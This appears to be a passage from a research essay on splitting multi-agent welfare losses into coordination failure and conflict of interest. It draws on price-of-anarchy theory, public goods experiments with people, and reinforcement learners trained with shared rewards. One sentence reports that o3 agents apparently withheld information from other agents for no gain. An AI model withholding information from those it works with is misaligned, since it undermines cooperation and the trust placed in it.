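A game with equal payoffs can also have a low price of anarchy, although the term suggests selfishness. *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that share one objective and can change their actions together in groups of up to k. When k = 1, each agent decides separately. When k equals the number of agents, they can all change their actions together, as if they had a single controller, and only the best outcomes are stable.

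The two hot-dog vendors who pool their earnings can get stuck at a mean of $220 when $340 is possible. If neither vendor randomises, the price of anarchy for k = 1 is therefore 220/340, or 0.65. It rises to 1 for k = 2, because the vendors can swap places together. In a k = 1 equilibrium where neither randomises, the pair can lose at most $120 to poor coordination.

Sharing a reward can even create bad equilibria that the original game did not have. Suppose two households each choose between an old generator that costs $10 a day and a new one that costs $1. The users of a generator split its cost equally, and an unused generator costs nothing. In the original game, each household cares only about its own share. The new generator is always cheaper, so both use it and pay $0.50 each. In the control version, each household cares only about the total cost. If both are using the old generator,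 the total is $10, and a household that switches alone raises it to $11, so neither wants to switch first. If a group gets stuck there, its mean payoff is −5 in the control version, compared with −0.5 in the original, so the motive gap is −4.5.

Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) prove general results of this kind in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*. Their players put a weight α on the group's total cost and 1 − α on their own cost. Because these are costs, a higher price of anarchy is worse. In cost-sharing games with n players who have the same α, the price of anarchy can reach n/(1 − α). For the two households, this maximum is 2 if they are selfish and 10 if α = 0.8, which is just enough to trap them with the old generator. The maximum grows without limit as α approaches 1.

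This happens because altruistic players refuse some moves that would help them but harm others, which makes more outcomes stable, both good and bad. In these games, the worst equilibrium gets worse with altruism, while the guarantee for the best equilibrium improves. The effect is different in other types of game. In the utility games that Chen and colleagues study, where players build facilities and welfare depends on everything they build, altruism leaves the price of anarchy at 2. In a simple congestion game where every player picks one option from the same list, it falls from 4/3 for selfish players to 1 for fully altruistic ones, if they do not randomise.

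W_shared is therefore not an upper limit on what separate agents can achieve. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) compares rewarding agents that share out resources with the group's welfare and with individual rewards designed to give the best guarantee. The designed rewards improved the price of anarchy by a factor of about 1.14 on average, so a negative motive gap can be a real result rather than noise or a mistake in the code.

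### When the parts can be read as causes

The equation would hold even if the four scores came from unrelated experiments. An experimenter needs stronger assumptions to claim that the conflict of interest caused a loss equal to the motive gap.

One assumption is that the agents have and use the same coordination skill in both versions. If they understand the pooled reward less well than their own, W_shared will be too low and the motive gap will look too small. The same happens if they ignore the shared reward, as the o3 agents seemed to do when they withheld information for no gain. The control version may also require skills that the original does not, such as deciding which car takes the beach road.

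The experimenter also needs to know the best possible outcome, W*. In the fishery, W* is 130 tons per agent, though it would be easy to use 120, the result of steady sustainable fishing, by mistake. An error in W* changes the controller loss and every percentage of the total loss, but not the coordination loss or the motive gap in tons. When nobody knows the optimum, as in most realistic tasks, it is safer to report those two differences than percentages.

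Welfare must be defined the same way in both scores. If each agent in the control version receives the group's total reward, the experimenter has to convert that total to a mean before subtracting. Welfare should also exclude any bonuses for helpful acts. Sampling error matters too, because each difference combines the errors of two scores.

The last assumption is that skill and motive do not interact, meaning that removing the conflict has the same effect however skilled the agents are. This is often false. Suppose that the lake survives only if the agents can forecast its growth and also want to preserve it:

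| Tons per agent (invented) | Individual reward | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents that forecast badly** | 32 | 32 |
| **Agents that forecast perfectly** | 32 | 130 |

Pooling the reward of bad forecasters brings no improvement, so the motive gap is 0 and the whole loss of 98 tons seems to come from poor forecasting. Improving the forecasting first also brings no improvement, but pooling the reward afterwards gains all 98 tons, so the conflict seems to cause the whole loss. Averaging the two answers would assign 49 tons to each cause but hide the most useful fact, that neither remedy works alone.

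Sometimes either improving coordination skill or removing the conflict would be enough to prevent the loss. If skilled negotiators could agree on enforceable quotas, they would save the lake despite the conflict. Pooling the reward might save it too, and the experimenter would then blame the conflict for a loss that better negotiators could also have prevented. The same problem arises to a lesser degree in the meeting game, where an experimenter who removes the conflict first attributes 10% of the loss to it. An experimenter who improves skill first would attribute none of the loss to the conflict, because players with perfect coordination skill would meet every time despite their different preferences.

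An experimenter can test whether this matters in a given task by improving the agents' skill while keeping the individual rewards, for example by giving them an accurate forecast or a way to make binding agreements. Yadav and colleagues did something similar in their information-sharing task, using software to take over the agents' requests in one condition and their replies in another. This let them trace the failure to a particular behaviour, which they could not have done by changing the payoffs alone.

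### Measuring alignment and capability separately

Sourbut and colleagues define separate measures for how much agents' interests agree and how well the agents perform. Their setting is the delegation game, in which each person hands all decisions to one agent. It has four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- **Individual alignment:** how closely an agent's preferences match those of the person it serves. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0.
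- **Individual capability:** how close an agent comes to its best response. If its available actions would give it between 0 and 10, given what the others do, and it gets 8, it scores 0.8.
- **Collective alignment:** how closely the agents' preferences match one another. Only agents with identical preferences score 1.
- **Collective capability:** how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome the agents can be relied on to close.

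To calculate collective alignment, Sourbut and colleagues put the agents' payoffs on a common scale and measure how far each agent's payoffs are from the group's. With the settings from their experiments, the formula is simple for a symmetrical two-player game:

Collective alignment = 1 − (size of the zero-sum part) / (size of a player's payoffs)

The size of a set of payoffs is the square root of the sum of their squared differences from their average, taken over all outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the zero-sum part (0, −2.5, 2.5, 0) has a size of 3.54 and Row's payoffs (3, 0, 5, 1) have a size of 3.84, so collective alignment is 0.08. The control version has no zero-sum part, so its collective alignment is 1.

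Collective capability builds on the price of anarchy. Let W_eq be the agents' welfare at the worst equilibrium. Agents that always choose best responses and have a collective capability of c reach at least:

W_eq + c × (W* − W_eq)

For the two cars, W_eq is 3 and W* is 4, so a collective capability of 0.5 guarantees a mean of at least 3.5. Because the measure uses the worst equilibrium, it also covers cases where players with identical interests fail to settle on a good equilibrium. In the control version of the meeting game, players who toss coins have a collective capability of 0.

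Collective capability is broader than coordination skill. Two players who cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma have a collective capability of 1 whether they do it through enforceable promises, social norms or kindness, because the definition leaves the mechanism open by design. In a mixed-motive game, collective capability therefore combines coordination skill with cooperative disposition, but in a control version, where the players' motives don't conflict, it comes much closer to coordination skill alone.

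Sourbut and colleagues use the measures to limit how much welfare the people can lose compared with their best possible outcome. In outline:

Loss ≤ misalignment + r × [individual errors + (1 − c) × (W* − W_eq)] + weighting

The misalignment term is zero if every agent shares its user's preferences. The individual-error term is how far agents could fall below W_eq by choosing imperfectly. The factor r converts the agents' payoffs into the users' payoffs. The weighting term arises when the agents' payoffs give some users more weight than the welfare measure does. If everything except cooperation is perfect, only (1 − c) × (W* − W_eq) remains, which is 0.5 for the two cars when c = 0.5.

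Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games, perfect players all get their highest possible payoff, but slightly imperfect players can end up close to the worst possible welfare.

Collective alignment limits a different quantity, the gap between W* and the welfare if all players could have their favourite outcome at once. In the prisoner's dilemma, that ideal is 5 and W* is 3, since each player would like to be the only defector. The gap closes as collective alignment approaches 1. The split into controller loss, coordination loss and motive gap starts from W*, so it leaves out this loss from conflict.

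However, high alignment does not ensure a good result. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with the traveller's dilemma. In a common version, an airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner to claim between $2 and $100. Both receive the lower claim, but the airline takes $2 from whoever claimed more and adds $2 for whoever claimed less. If both plan to claim $100, one can get $101 by claiming $99. The other then does better with $98, and so on down to $2. The only equilibrium is for both to claim $2, although they could have had $100 each.

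The owners' payoffs never differ by more than $4, so their interests agree almost perfectly. As the upper limit on claims rises, the $4 matters less, and both collective alignment and the share of welfare lost at the equilibrium approach 1. Pooling the payoffs cancels the $2 transfers and makes claiming $100 at least as good as any other claim, so the motive gap is $98 per person even though the conflict is tiny.

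The table compares the four games, assuming that the players follow the equilibria described above and that the suitcase owners claim $100 when their payoffs are pooled.

| Game | Collective alignment | Loss as a share of W* | Motive gap as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.08 | 67% | 100% |
| Two cars | 0.35 | 25% | 20% |
| Meeting game | 0.57 | 56% | 10% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.92 | 98% | 100% |

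The motive gap measures how much welfare changes when the players' interests no longer conflict. That change depends on what the conflict leads the players to do, so the gap is a poor guide to how strongly their interests conflict.

An evaluator who doesn't know the whole game has to estimate these measures from observed outcomes. Sourbut and colleagues tried this on randomly generated games of various sizes and found alignment much easier to infer than capability. An evaluator can estimate alignment by comparing payoffs across the observed outcomes. Capability depends on what the agents could have achieved, which the evaluator can't observe if the group always plays the same way.

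They propose observing the agents both alone and together, because observing them in one setting reveals little about their capability in the other. If payoffs are never negative and there are enough observations, a group's collective capability is at most its lowest observed welfare divided by its highest. A group whose welfare varies between 2 and 3 scores at most 0.67. For a group that always gets 2, this upper limit is 1, even if the group could have done much better.

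A matched pair has the same limitation, because it measures the agents only together. A single-controller run helps by showing how well one agent does when it controls the whole task, but making every decision is a different skill from responding well to other agents' decisions.

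## What happened in experiments with people when the conflict was removed?

Economists have been trying to separate people's motives from their mistakes since the 1990s, mostly with the linear public goods game. *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (Andreoni, 1995) used a version in which five players each get 60 tokens a round. A player earns one cent for every token they keep. Every token they contribute to the group earns half a cent for each of the five players, including the contributor. A contributed token thus earns the group 2.5 cents instead of one, but leaves the contributor half a cent worse off. Each player earns $1.50 a round if everyone contributes everything, and 60 cents if everyone keeps everything. A player who cares only about their own earnings should contribute nothing, whatever the others do.

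Most people contribute something anyway. According to Andreoni, players in earlier ten-round experiments typically began by contributing about half of their tokens and were still contributing 15–25% in the last round. The puzzle is the opposite of the one in the fishery, because people cooperate more than their payoffs give them reason to. One explanation is kindness, Andreoni's word for altruism, fairness and the pleasure of giving, all of which are cooperative dispositions. The other is confusion, where players don't realise that contributing costs them money. Confusion is a more basic problem than poor coordination skill, since a player can find the selfish choice in this game without predicting what anyone else will do.

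Contributions alone don't show whether players are being generous or making mistakes, because when the selfish choice is zero, every error is a contribution. Someone who picked a number at random would contribute half of their tokens on average and look generous. Researchers have tried to measure the mistakes by paying players according to rank, replacing the other players with computers, and making contributions profitable for the contributor.

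### Paying players by rank

Andreoni kept the rules of the game but changed how players earned cash. Each round, the player with the highest score in a group got 95 cents, and the others got 87, 80, 73 and 65 cents in order of score. Players who contributed still fell behind, so contributing nothing was still best. But the prizes added up to the same amount every round, so players couldn't increase the group's earnings by contributing. This is the reverse of a common-interest control, because it removes the players' common interest and keeps the conflict. Andreoni reasoned that anyone who still contributed was probably confused.

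Players who earn cash by rank also learn their rank, and knowing it could itself affect them. Andreoni therefore added a condition in which players saw their rank but earned cash in the ordinary way. He assigned 40 economics students to each condition and shuffled the groups every round so that nobody could build a reputation.

| Condition | Share of tokens contributed | Players contributing something in an average round |
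|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pay | 44.1% | 72% |
| Ordinary pay, rank shown | 22.8% | 57% |
| Pay by rank | 12.6% | 26% |

Andreoni counted a player as cooperating in a round if they contributed anything at all. On average, a third of this cooperation remained when he paid players by rank, and he attributed that part to confusion. Another 43% disappeared when he paid players by rank instead of only showing them their rank, and he attributed that part to kindness. The remaining 23% disappeared when he only showed players their rank, and could be due to either. Kindness therefore accounts for 43% to 67% of the cooperation. Confusion accounted for 81% of cooperation in the first round but only 14% in the last.

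These figures probably overstate confusion. Payment by rank is harder to understand than ordinary payment, and it doesn't stop people from being kind. One student contributed nothing for the first half of the rank-payment game and then contributed everything to "give others a chance", and Andreoni's method counted him as confused.

Contributions fell by almost half when players were shown their rank, even though this didn't change their pay. Seeing their rank may have helped them realize that contributing cost them money, or it may have made them want to win.

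### Replacing the other players with computers

Houser and Kurzban's *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2002) compared students who played with each other to students who played with computers. Twenty students played the ordinary game in groups of four, with 50 tokens each and the same half-cent return. Another 32 each played with three computers, knowing that their partners were computers and that nothing they did would affect the computers' contributions. These students couldn't help another participant or encourage anyone to reciprocate, so Houser and Kurzban attributed their contributions to confusion.

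Students with human partners contributed 52.8% of their tokens, and those with computer partners contributed 28.6%. If confusion was equally common in both conditions, it accounts for 54% of contributions in the ordinary game, which is similar to Andreoni's estimate. Houser and Kurzban's design probably understates confusion, because students with computer partners learned before each round how much the computers would contribute, which may have made the incentives easier to see. But some of these students may have contributed to save the experimenters money or to avoid looking greedy, which would make the design overstate confusion.

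Over the ten rounds, contributions fell from 46% to 14% with computer partners and from 62% to 51% with human partners. Houser and Kurzban concluded that falling confusion could explain the entire decline in the ordinary game. But contributions fell more with computer partners, so the gap between the two conditions, which is their measure of social motives, grew from 16 to 37 percentage points. Students may have become more willing to cooperate as they learned the game, or confusion may have worn off more slowly among those with human partners. There were only five human groups, so chance could also have played a part.

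Burton-Chellew and West (2013) went further and hid the existence of the other players. The study had 236 participants, according to Live Science. In one version, participants could put money into a "black box" that returned an amount set by an equation. They contributed about as much as people did in the standard game, although they had no reason to think anyone else would benefit. This suggests that researchers can explain typical contributions without assuming kindness. But the similar averages could have different causes, because people facing an unknown box may contribute to find out what it does, whereas people in the standard game know the rules. In another version, players saw how much their groupmates had contributed and received, and they gave less, as did Andreoni's students who saw their rank.

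### Making contributions profitable

The closest of these designs to a common-interest control raises the return on contributions so that a contributed token earns the contributor more than a kept one. Players should then contribute everything, whether they want to make money or help the group. Mistakes now lower contributions instead of raising them, because players can't contribute more than all their tokens.

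This gives a test of the confusion explanation. Suppose that a fraction f of players choose at random and the rest maximise their own income. In the ordinary game, the random players contribute half of their tokens on average and the others contribute nothing, so the average share contributed is f/2. In the high-return game, the random players withhold half on average and the others withhold nothing, so the average share withheld is also f/2. If confusion alone explains the results, these two shares should be equal. A larger share contributed in the ordinary game suggests kindness, while a larger share withheld in the high-return game suggests that some players have a reason not to contribute even when it pays.

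*The "Spite" Dilemma in Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Experiments* (Saijo and Nakamura, 1995) made this comparison with students in Japan. Each of seven players got ten units a round. A contributed unit returned 0.7 units to every player in the ordinary game and 1/0.7, or about 1.43, in the high-return game. Groups played ten rounds of each game, in an order that varied between groups. *The Spite Dilemma Revisited* (Saijo, Shen and colleagues, 2007) repeated the experiment with 56 students in Shanghai and compared them with 56 of the Japanese students.

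Brandts, Saijo and Schram (2000), in *A Four Country Comparison of Spite, Cooperation and Errors*, tested 240 students in Japan, the Netherlands, Spain and the United States. Players in groups of four each divided nine tokens between themselves and the group. Each round they made this choice for ten different returns, and a die throw decided which choice counted. In the main sessions, contributing was profitable at two of the ten returns. In additional sessions in Japan and the Netherlands, it was profitable at five, and the experimenters matched the cost of mistakenly contributing to the cost of mistakenly withholding. For example, a Japanese player lost 2 yen for each token withheld at one return and 2 yen for each token contributed at another.

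| Players | Withheld when contributing was profitable | Contributed when it was costly |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, ordinary game first | 25% | 18% |
| Japan, high-return game first | 42% | 22% |
| China, ordinary game first | 10% | 41% |
| China, high-return game first | 26% | 36% |
| Four countries, main sessions | 8% | 22% |
| Japan and the Netherlands, matched costs | 9% | 36% |

(For the four-country sessions, the last column covers only the returns at which contributing still benefited the group as a whole.)

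None of these samples contributed everything on average, even though doing so would have earned them more money. The Japanese students who played the high-return game first withheld 42% of their units in that game and lost 0.43 units on each one they withheld. In the ordinary game, the same students contributed 22%. Mistakes alone could account for those contributions, since the share withheld in the high-return game was almost twice as large. Without the high-return game, a researcher might have taken the 22% for moderate kindness.

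The other samples suggest that kindness matters. In the sessions with matched costs, players contributed 36% of their tokens when contributing was costly and withheld 9% when it was profitable. If players make equally costly mistakes equally often in both directions, mistakes explain only about a quarter of the costly contributions. By the same calculation, mistakes explain about a quarter of such contributions among the Chinese students who began with the ordinary game and almost three quarters among those who began with the high-return game. A contribution in the ordinary game is therefore weak evidence of kindness by itself, and a correction for mistakes that fits one sample can be badly wrong for another.

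Unfamiliarity seems to explain part of the shortfall. In both countries, students withheld much less in the high-return game if they had already played ten rounds of the ordinary game. Practice may have taught them to read the payoff table, or the new incentives may have been obvious because contributing had lowered their own payoff in the first game and raised it in the second.

Kümmerli and colleagues (2010) also ran games in which full contribution maximised the contributor's own income. Contributions were higher than in the ordinary game but again fell short of 100%. The researchers suggested that people resist extreme choices, including both zero and full contributions. Players also contributed less than the full amount in a similar game run by Burton-Chellew and West. But people don't always avoid extremes. In one of the Shanghai groups, which had played the ordinary game first, players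 contributed all ten units in 67 of their 70 high-return choices.

### Spite and relative payoff

Saijo and Nakamura explained the shortfall differently. They argued that some players cared more about their rank in the group than about their earnings, and called the resulting behaviour spiteful. Such players would have a reason to withhold money even in the high-return game.

To see why, let each player start with w units, let cᵢ be player i's contribution, let C be the group's total contribution and let α be the return. Player i's payoff is then:

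Payoffᵢ = w − cᵢ + αC

Every player gets the same αC, so it cancels out when we compare two players:

Payoffᵢ − Payoffⱼ = cⱼ − cᵢ

The difference between two players' payoffs does not depend on the return α. A player who withholds one unit more than another finishes one unit ahead, whether or not contributing is profitable. If all seven players contribute ten units in the high-return game, each ends up with 100. If one withholds everything, that player gets 95.7, which is 4.3 less than they would get by contributing but 10 more than the 85.7 each of the others gets.

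A player who cares only about rank therefore contributes nothing in either game. One student in Shanghai came close, contributing one unit in each of the ten high-return rounds and nothing in the ten ordinary rounds. Such steady choices don't look random, but a student who misread the payoff table might also have made them.

Saijo and colleagues looked for spite in how players reacted to one another. They estimated that Japanese players who made low contributions in the high-return game tended to give less after the others had given more. This is weak evidence of spite because they classified contributions as low using the same contributions they were trying to predict, which would tend to produce this pattern in any group. The estimated effects were also slightly larger in China (−0.23 and −0.19, compared with −0.17 and −0.16 in Japan), but Saijo and colleagues saw no sign of spite there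 because the estimates were not statistically significant.

In the questionnaire, more than half of the Chinese students said they had noticed that withholding money could put them ahead of others, but that they wanted to earn as much as possible. Confusion about relative payoffs therefore can't explain why most of them didn't act spitefully.

Other researchers have had mixed results. Saijo and colleagues report that a Canadian team found no spite with the original design, while an experiment with a different design found more spite in Japan than in the United States. Brandts and colleagues found no significant differences between their four countries. When contributing was profitable, players in the main sessions withheld 13% of their tokens in the United States, 11% in Japan, 6% in the Netherlands and 3% in Spain. Brandts and colleagues suggest that spite may be an impulsive reaction and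 that players who make ten decisions at once think more carefully.

Their sessions with matched costs also show that players withheld more tokens when getting ahead cost less. At one extreme, a Japanese player who withheld a token lost 18 yen to gain a lead of 2 yen over the others. At the other, the player lost 2 yen to gain a lead of 18. On average, players in the two countries withheld 0.43 of their nine tokens in the first case and 1.29 in the second. Spite would produce this increase, but so would carelessness, because mistakes were also cheaper in the second case. Even then, players withheld only 14% of their tokens, so not many of them can have cared much about winning.

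The payoffs in these high-return games are aligned but not identical, so a player can still fall behind others by contributing. A shared reward prevents this. If Andreoni's five players split their total earnings equally, each would gain a fifth of a cent when anyone kept a token and half a cent when anyone contributed one, so withholding a token would lower everyone's payoff by the same amount. None of the experimenters here paid players this way, so we can't tell from their results how much of the shortfall would remain if rivalry within the group were impossible.

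### Is the kindness real?

Several results suggest that many contributors know which choice would earn them the most. After the last round, Andreoni asked his students which choices would earn the most in two examples. In each condition, 38 of 40 answered correctly. In the ordinary game, 22 of the 40 students had still contributed something in that round, so at least 20 of those 22 could work out the selfish choice by then. The test came too late to show what students had understood in earlier rounds, when they contributed more.

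Kocher and colleagues tried to remove confusion by telling people the optimal strategies, but this changed their behaviour little. If people contributed mainly because they couldn't find the selfish choice, this information should have made a large difference. The result fits better with the view that people understand the cost of contributing and do it anyway.

Contributions also nearly stopped when they no longer helped the group. At two of the returns in Brandts and colleagues' main sessions, a contributed token cost the contributor more than the other three players gained together, and players gave an average of less than 0.4 tokens out of nine. Contributions fell gradually as the cost rose, from 3.65 tokens at the lowest positive cost to 0.75 at the highest cost that still benefited the group, with no sharp drop once contributing became wasteful. We would expect low contributions at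 wasteful returns from people who want to help efficiently, but selfish players who make fewer mistakes when mistakes are more expensive would produce a similar decline. The sessions with matched costs are stronger evidence of a desire to help, because players there deviated four times as often in the generous direction as in the ungenerous one.

Researchers also disagree about why contributions decline over time. Andreoni's confused players seemed to learn the game, cooperate for a while and then give up when others didn't reciprocate. He suggested that "frustrated attempts at kindness" caused the decline, but Houser and Kurzban found little sign of such frustration. Players usually see both what their groupmates did and what they earned, so players who contribute less over time could be retaliating against selfish groupmates or learning what pays. Burton-Chellew and Guérin separated the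 two kinds of information in an experiment with 616 participants and concluded that learning matters more (*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, 2022).

A broader objection is that a modified game can't be compared directly with the ordinary one. Houser and Kurzban raise this objection to payment by rank, but it also applies to their own design, because students with computer partners knew the others' contributions in advance and had nobody to reciprocate with. To subtract one game's contributions from another's, researchers have to assume that confusion is equally common in both.

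This assumption is doubtful for high-return games too. A player who is both selfish and kind has to weigh one motive against the other in the ordinary game, but both motives favour contributing in the high-return game, so the choice is easier. Mistakes in the high-return game also do more harm. In the Japanese sessions with matched costs, a player who mistakenly withheld a token in the high-return game lost 2 yen and deprived each of the other three players of 20 yen. A player who mistakenly contributed a token in the ordinary range also lost 2 yen, but gave each of the others 20 yen. Someone who cares about others would take more care to avoid the first mistake. The shortfall in a high-return game may therefore understate how much confusion there is in the ordinary game, although any spite has the opposite effect because it makes the shortfall larger.

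## What happens when learning agents are paid the group's reward?

The players in the economists' experiments could care about something besides their pay, such as helping others or getting ahead of them. A reinforcement-learning agent has no goal beyond the reward the experimenter gives it, so a shared reward removes the conflict of interest. Researchers have trained such agents on many social dilemmas with both individual and shared rewards. Sharing rewards usually raises the group's score, often by a lot. But it also makes it harder for each agent to learn which of its actions were useful, so agents with the same interests can still play badly.

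### How independent learners work

An agent's policy is a neural network that assigns each possible action a probability based on what the agent can see. At first the actions are close to random. After each batch of play, the learning algorithm compares the reward that followed each action with the reward it had predicted. It then makes actions that did better than predicted more likely and the others less likely. Many of the experiments below use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which also limits how far a policy can change in one update.

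Independent learners each go through this process with their own observations and rewards, and treat the other agents as part of the environment. Du and colleagues point out that this environment keeps changing, because a change in one agent's policy also changes the results of the other agents' actions. If the experimenter switches to a shared reward, the only difference for an agent is the number it receives after each step, and it doesn't find out who earned that reward.

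### Nine games with five levels of sharing

Guo and colleagues trained independent PPO agents on the nine games in SocialJax. Two to seven agents move around a grid, and each sees only an 11-by-11 block of squares. The games are:

- Coins: collecting any coin earns 1, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, that agent loses 2.
- Commons Harvest: apples earn 1 each and grow back only if other apples remain nearby. The map is open in one version. In the other two, the apples are in rooms that one agent (Closed) or two agents (Partnership) can defend.
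- Clean Up: apples earn 1 each but grow only if agents keep a river clean, and cleaning earns nothing.
- Coop Mining: an agent can mine iron alone for 1, or gold with one to three others for 8 each.
- Mushrooms: some mushrooms reward the agent that eats them, and others reward only the rest of the group.
- Gift Refinement: a token is worth 1 to the agent that consumes it. Giving it away turns it into three tokens, and the recipient can triple those once more by giving them away.
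- Prisoner's Dilemma Arena: agents gather "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, which determine their payoffs when they confront one another.

The table shows the mean return, the reward collected over an episode. The ratio is how much each agent counts another agent's reward relative to its own, from 0 (individual reward) to 1 (fully shared, or "common", reward).

| Game | Individual | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.75 | Common |
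|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
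| Prisoner's Dilemma | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 |

Agents did better with common reward than with individual reward in all nine games. The change in their behaviour is clearest in Coins. With individual rewards, they collected about 101 coins of their own colour. Each coin of the other colour lowers the pair's combined reward by a net 1, so a return of 39 implies that they also took about 62 of those. The total of 163 is almost the same as the 164 they collected with common reward, when nearly every coin was their own colour. The agents were equally good at collecting coins in both versions, and the conflict only affected whose coins they took.

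The rules of Coins also explain why half sharing was enough. At a ratio of q, an agent gains 1 − 2q if it takes the other's coin, and q if it leaves the coin and the other agent picks it up. Leaving the coin is better once q is above 1/3, and the return did jump between ratios of 0.25 and 0.5. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends Willis and colleagues' measure, the highest s that resolves the dilemma, from simple games to games that unfold over many steps.

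The same reasoning works less well for Gift Refinement. An agent that gives away a token loses 1 and lets another agent gain 3, which should be worthwhile at any ratio above 1/3. But the return was only 299 at a ratio of 0.5 and 342 at 0.75, compared with 505 for common reward. Guo and colleagues suggest that the temptation to free-ride is especially strong in this game. Under the rules, though, giving already earns more reward than consuming at those ratios, so the agents may learn to give more reliably when the advantage is larger.

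### How the choice of ceiling changes the result

The motive gap (W_shared − W_mixed) is the return with common reward minus the return with individual reward. The next table compares this gap with the whole loss, measured from the best return at any level of sharing.

| Game | Motive gap | Best return minus individual return | Motive gap as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 125 | 125 | 100% |
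| Harvest: Open | 353 | 353 | 100% |
| Gift Refinement | 400 | 400 | 100% |
| Coop Mining | 280 | 295 | 95% |
| Mushrooms | 166 | 183 | 91% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 83 | 116 | 72% |
| Clean Up | 970 | 1,780 | 54% |

In Clean Up, agents with common reward earned 970, while agents with half sharing earned 1,780. The common-reward agents could have behaved exactly as the half-sharing agents did, and every one of them would have received more reward, so conflicting interests can't explain the gap. At least 810 of the loss, or 46%, must come from a failure to learn or to coordinate. The true figure could be higher, because 1,780 may not be the best possible return either. An evaluator who treated the common-reward return as the best possible would miss this failure, because they would blame the conflict for the entire loss in every game.

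The other differences are less certain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, half sharing beat common reward by 33, but the standard deviations across training runs were 23 and 17. Picking the highest of five noisy averages also tends to overstate its true value. In Clean Up, the standard deviations were 340 and 90, which are small compared with the difference of 810.

The agents with common reward cleaned about 110 river tiles, and the agents with half sharing cleaned about 107. The agents with common reward were therefore apparently not neglecting the river, which suggests that the difference was in how well each group harvested the apples.

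In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022), Radke, Larson and Brecht found the same thing in an earlier experiment and looked at what each agent did. They trained six agents on a version of Clean Up and varied how much weight each agent put on its own reward, the mean reward of its two-agent team, and the mean reward of all six. Agents that put all the weight on the six-agent mean earned 230 each, while those that put 20% on their own reward and 80% on the six-agent mean earned 306 each, or 33% more.

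When rewards were fully shared, four agents typically cleaned the river and two picked apples. The pickers collected more than 700 apples each, and the cleaners received an equal share of the reward. That share was enough to keep the cleaners from learning to pick apples, although the group would have been better off with more pickers. When the agents put some weight on their own rewards, two cleaned and four picked.

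The 20% weight doubles what an agent gets from picking an apple. With full sharing, an apple is worth 1/6 to every agent, whoever picks it. With the mixed reward, it is worth 0.2 + 0.8/6 = 1/3 to the agent that picks it and 0.8/6 = 2/15 to each of the others, so agents still have a reason to clean. In SocialJax terms, this is a ratio of 0.4, close to the 0.5 that worked best for Guo and colleagues.

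Radke and colleagues also ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma with 25 agents. With full sharing, every agent learned to cooperate with all the others, which is the best possible result. Agents that share rewards fully have nothing left to coordinate in that game, whereas in Clean Up they still have to divide the work.

A group total can also hide an unequal division of the original rewards. The four cleaners in the fully shared version of Clean Up would have earned almost nothing if the experimenters had gone back to rewarding agents only for the apples they picked. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, give a two-player example in which an algorithm that maximises the total reward reaches the highest possible total, but one player's reward swings up and down on the way. They propose a training method that seeks a high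 total while taking individual rewards into account.

### Why a shared reward is harder to learn from

With a shared reward, an agent also receives rewards for everything its teammates did, so credit assignment gets harder as the group grows.

Suppose that each of n agents chooses between a right action, which earns 1, and a wrong action, which earns 0. At first they all choose at random. With individual rewards, an agent can tell which action is right after one attempt. With the mean as a shared reward, its right action raises the reward by only 1/n. Meanwhile its teammates' choices cause random variation with a standard deviation of √(n − 1)/(2n). The ratio of signal to noise is therefore:

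(1/n) ÷ (√(n − 1)/(2n)) = 2/√(n − 1)

If the agent tries both actions equally often and compares the average rewards, it needs 4(n − 1) trials for the expected difference to be twice its standard error.

| Agents | Effect of one agent's right action | Noise from teammates | Signal ÷ noise | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 16 |
| 17 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 64 |
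| 101 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 400 |

Giving each agent the group's total reward instead of the mean doesn't help, because it multiplies the signal and the noise by the same number. The noise falls as the teammates settle on their actions, so the problem is worst early in training.

A cleverer algorithm can do better than this simple comparison, but not by much. Bagnell and Ng studied the same kind of game in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* and proved that any algorithm that learns only from the group's reward needs, in the worst case, at least (0.32n − 1.39)/ln(n + 1) trials to get close to the best result. It needs this many because each trial produces one of only n + 1 possible scores, while any of 2ⁿ combinations of actions could be the right one. For 100,000 traffic lights that receive one city-wide score a day, the minimum is about 2,800 days. If the algorithm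 can see each light's own reward, the number of trials grows only with the logarithm of n, as long as each light affects few others and the lights try out enough different actions.

Individual rewards can therefore beat shared rewards when the agents' interests barely conflict. In *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026), drones learned faster and performed better with individual rewards, especially when there were more drones. The advantage was smaller when many tasks were within reach, because drones then received rewards often. The motive gap is negative in such cases, so an evaluator who looked only at the gap might conclude that conflict had helped the group.

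Giving agents the group's total also makes the rewards fed into the learning algorithm larger, which alone can change how well the agents learn. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), a study of Clean Up, Commons Harvest and other games, includes a check for this in methods that mix in other agents' rewards. One set of agents has only their own rewards rescaled, with no information about the other agents. If those agents improve as well, the benefit comes from the change of scale and not from including others' rewards.

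### Larger teams and lazy agents

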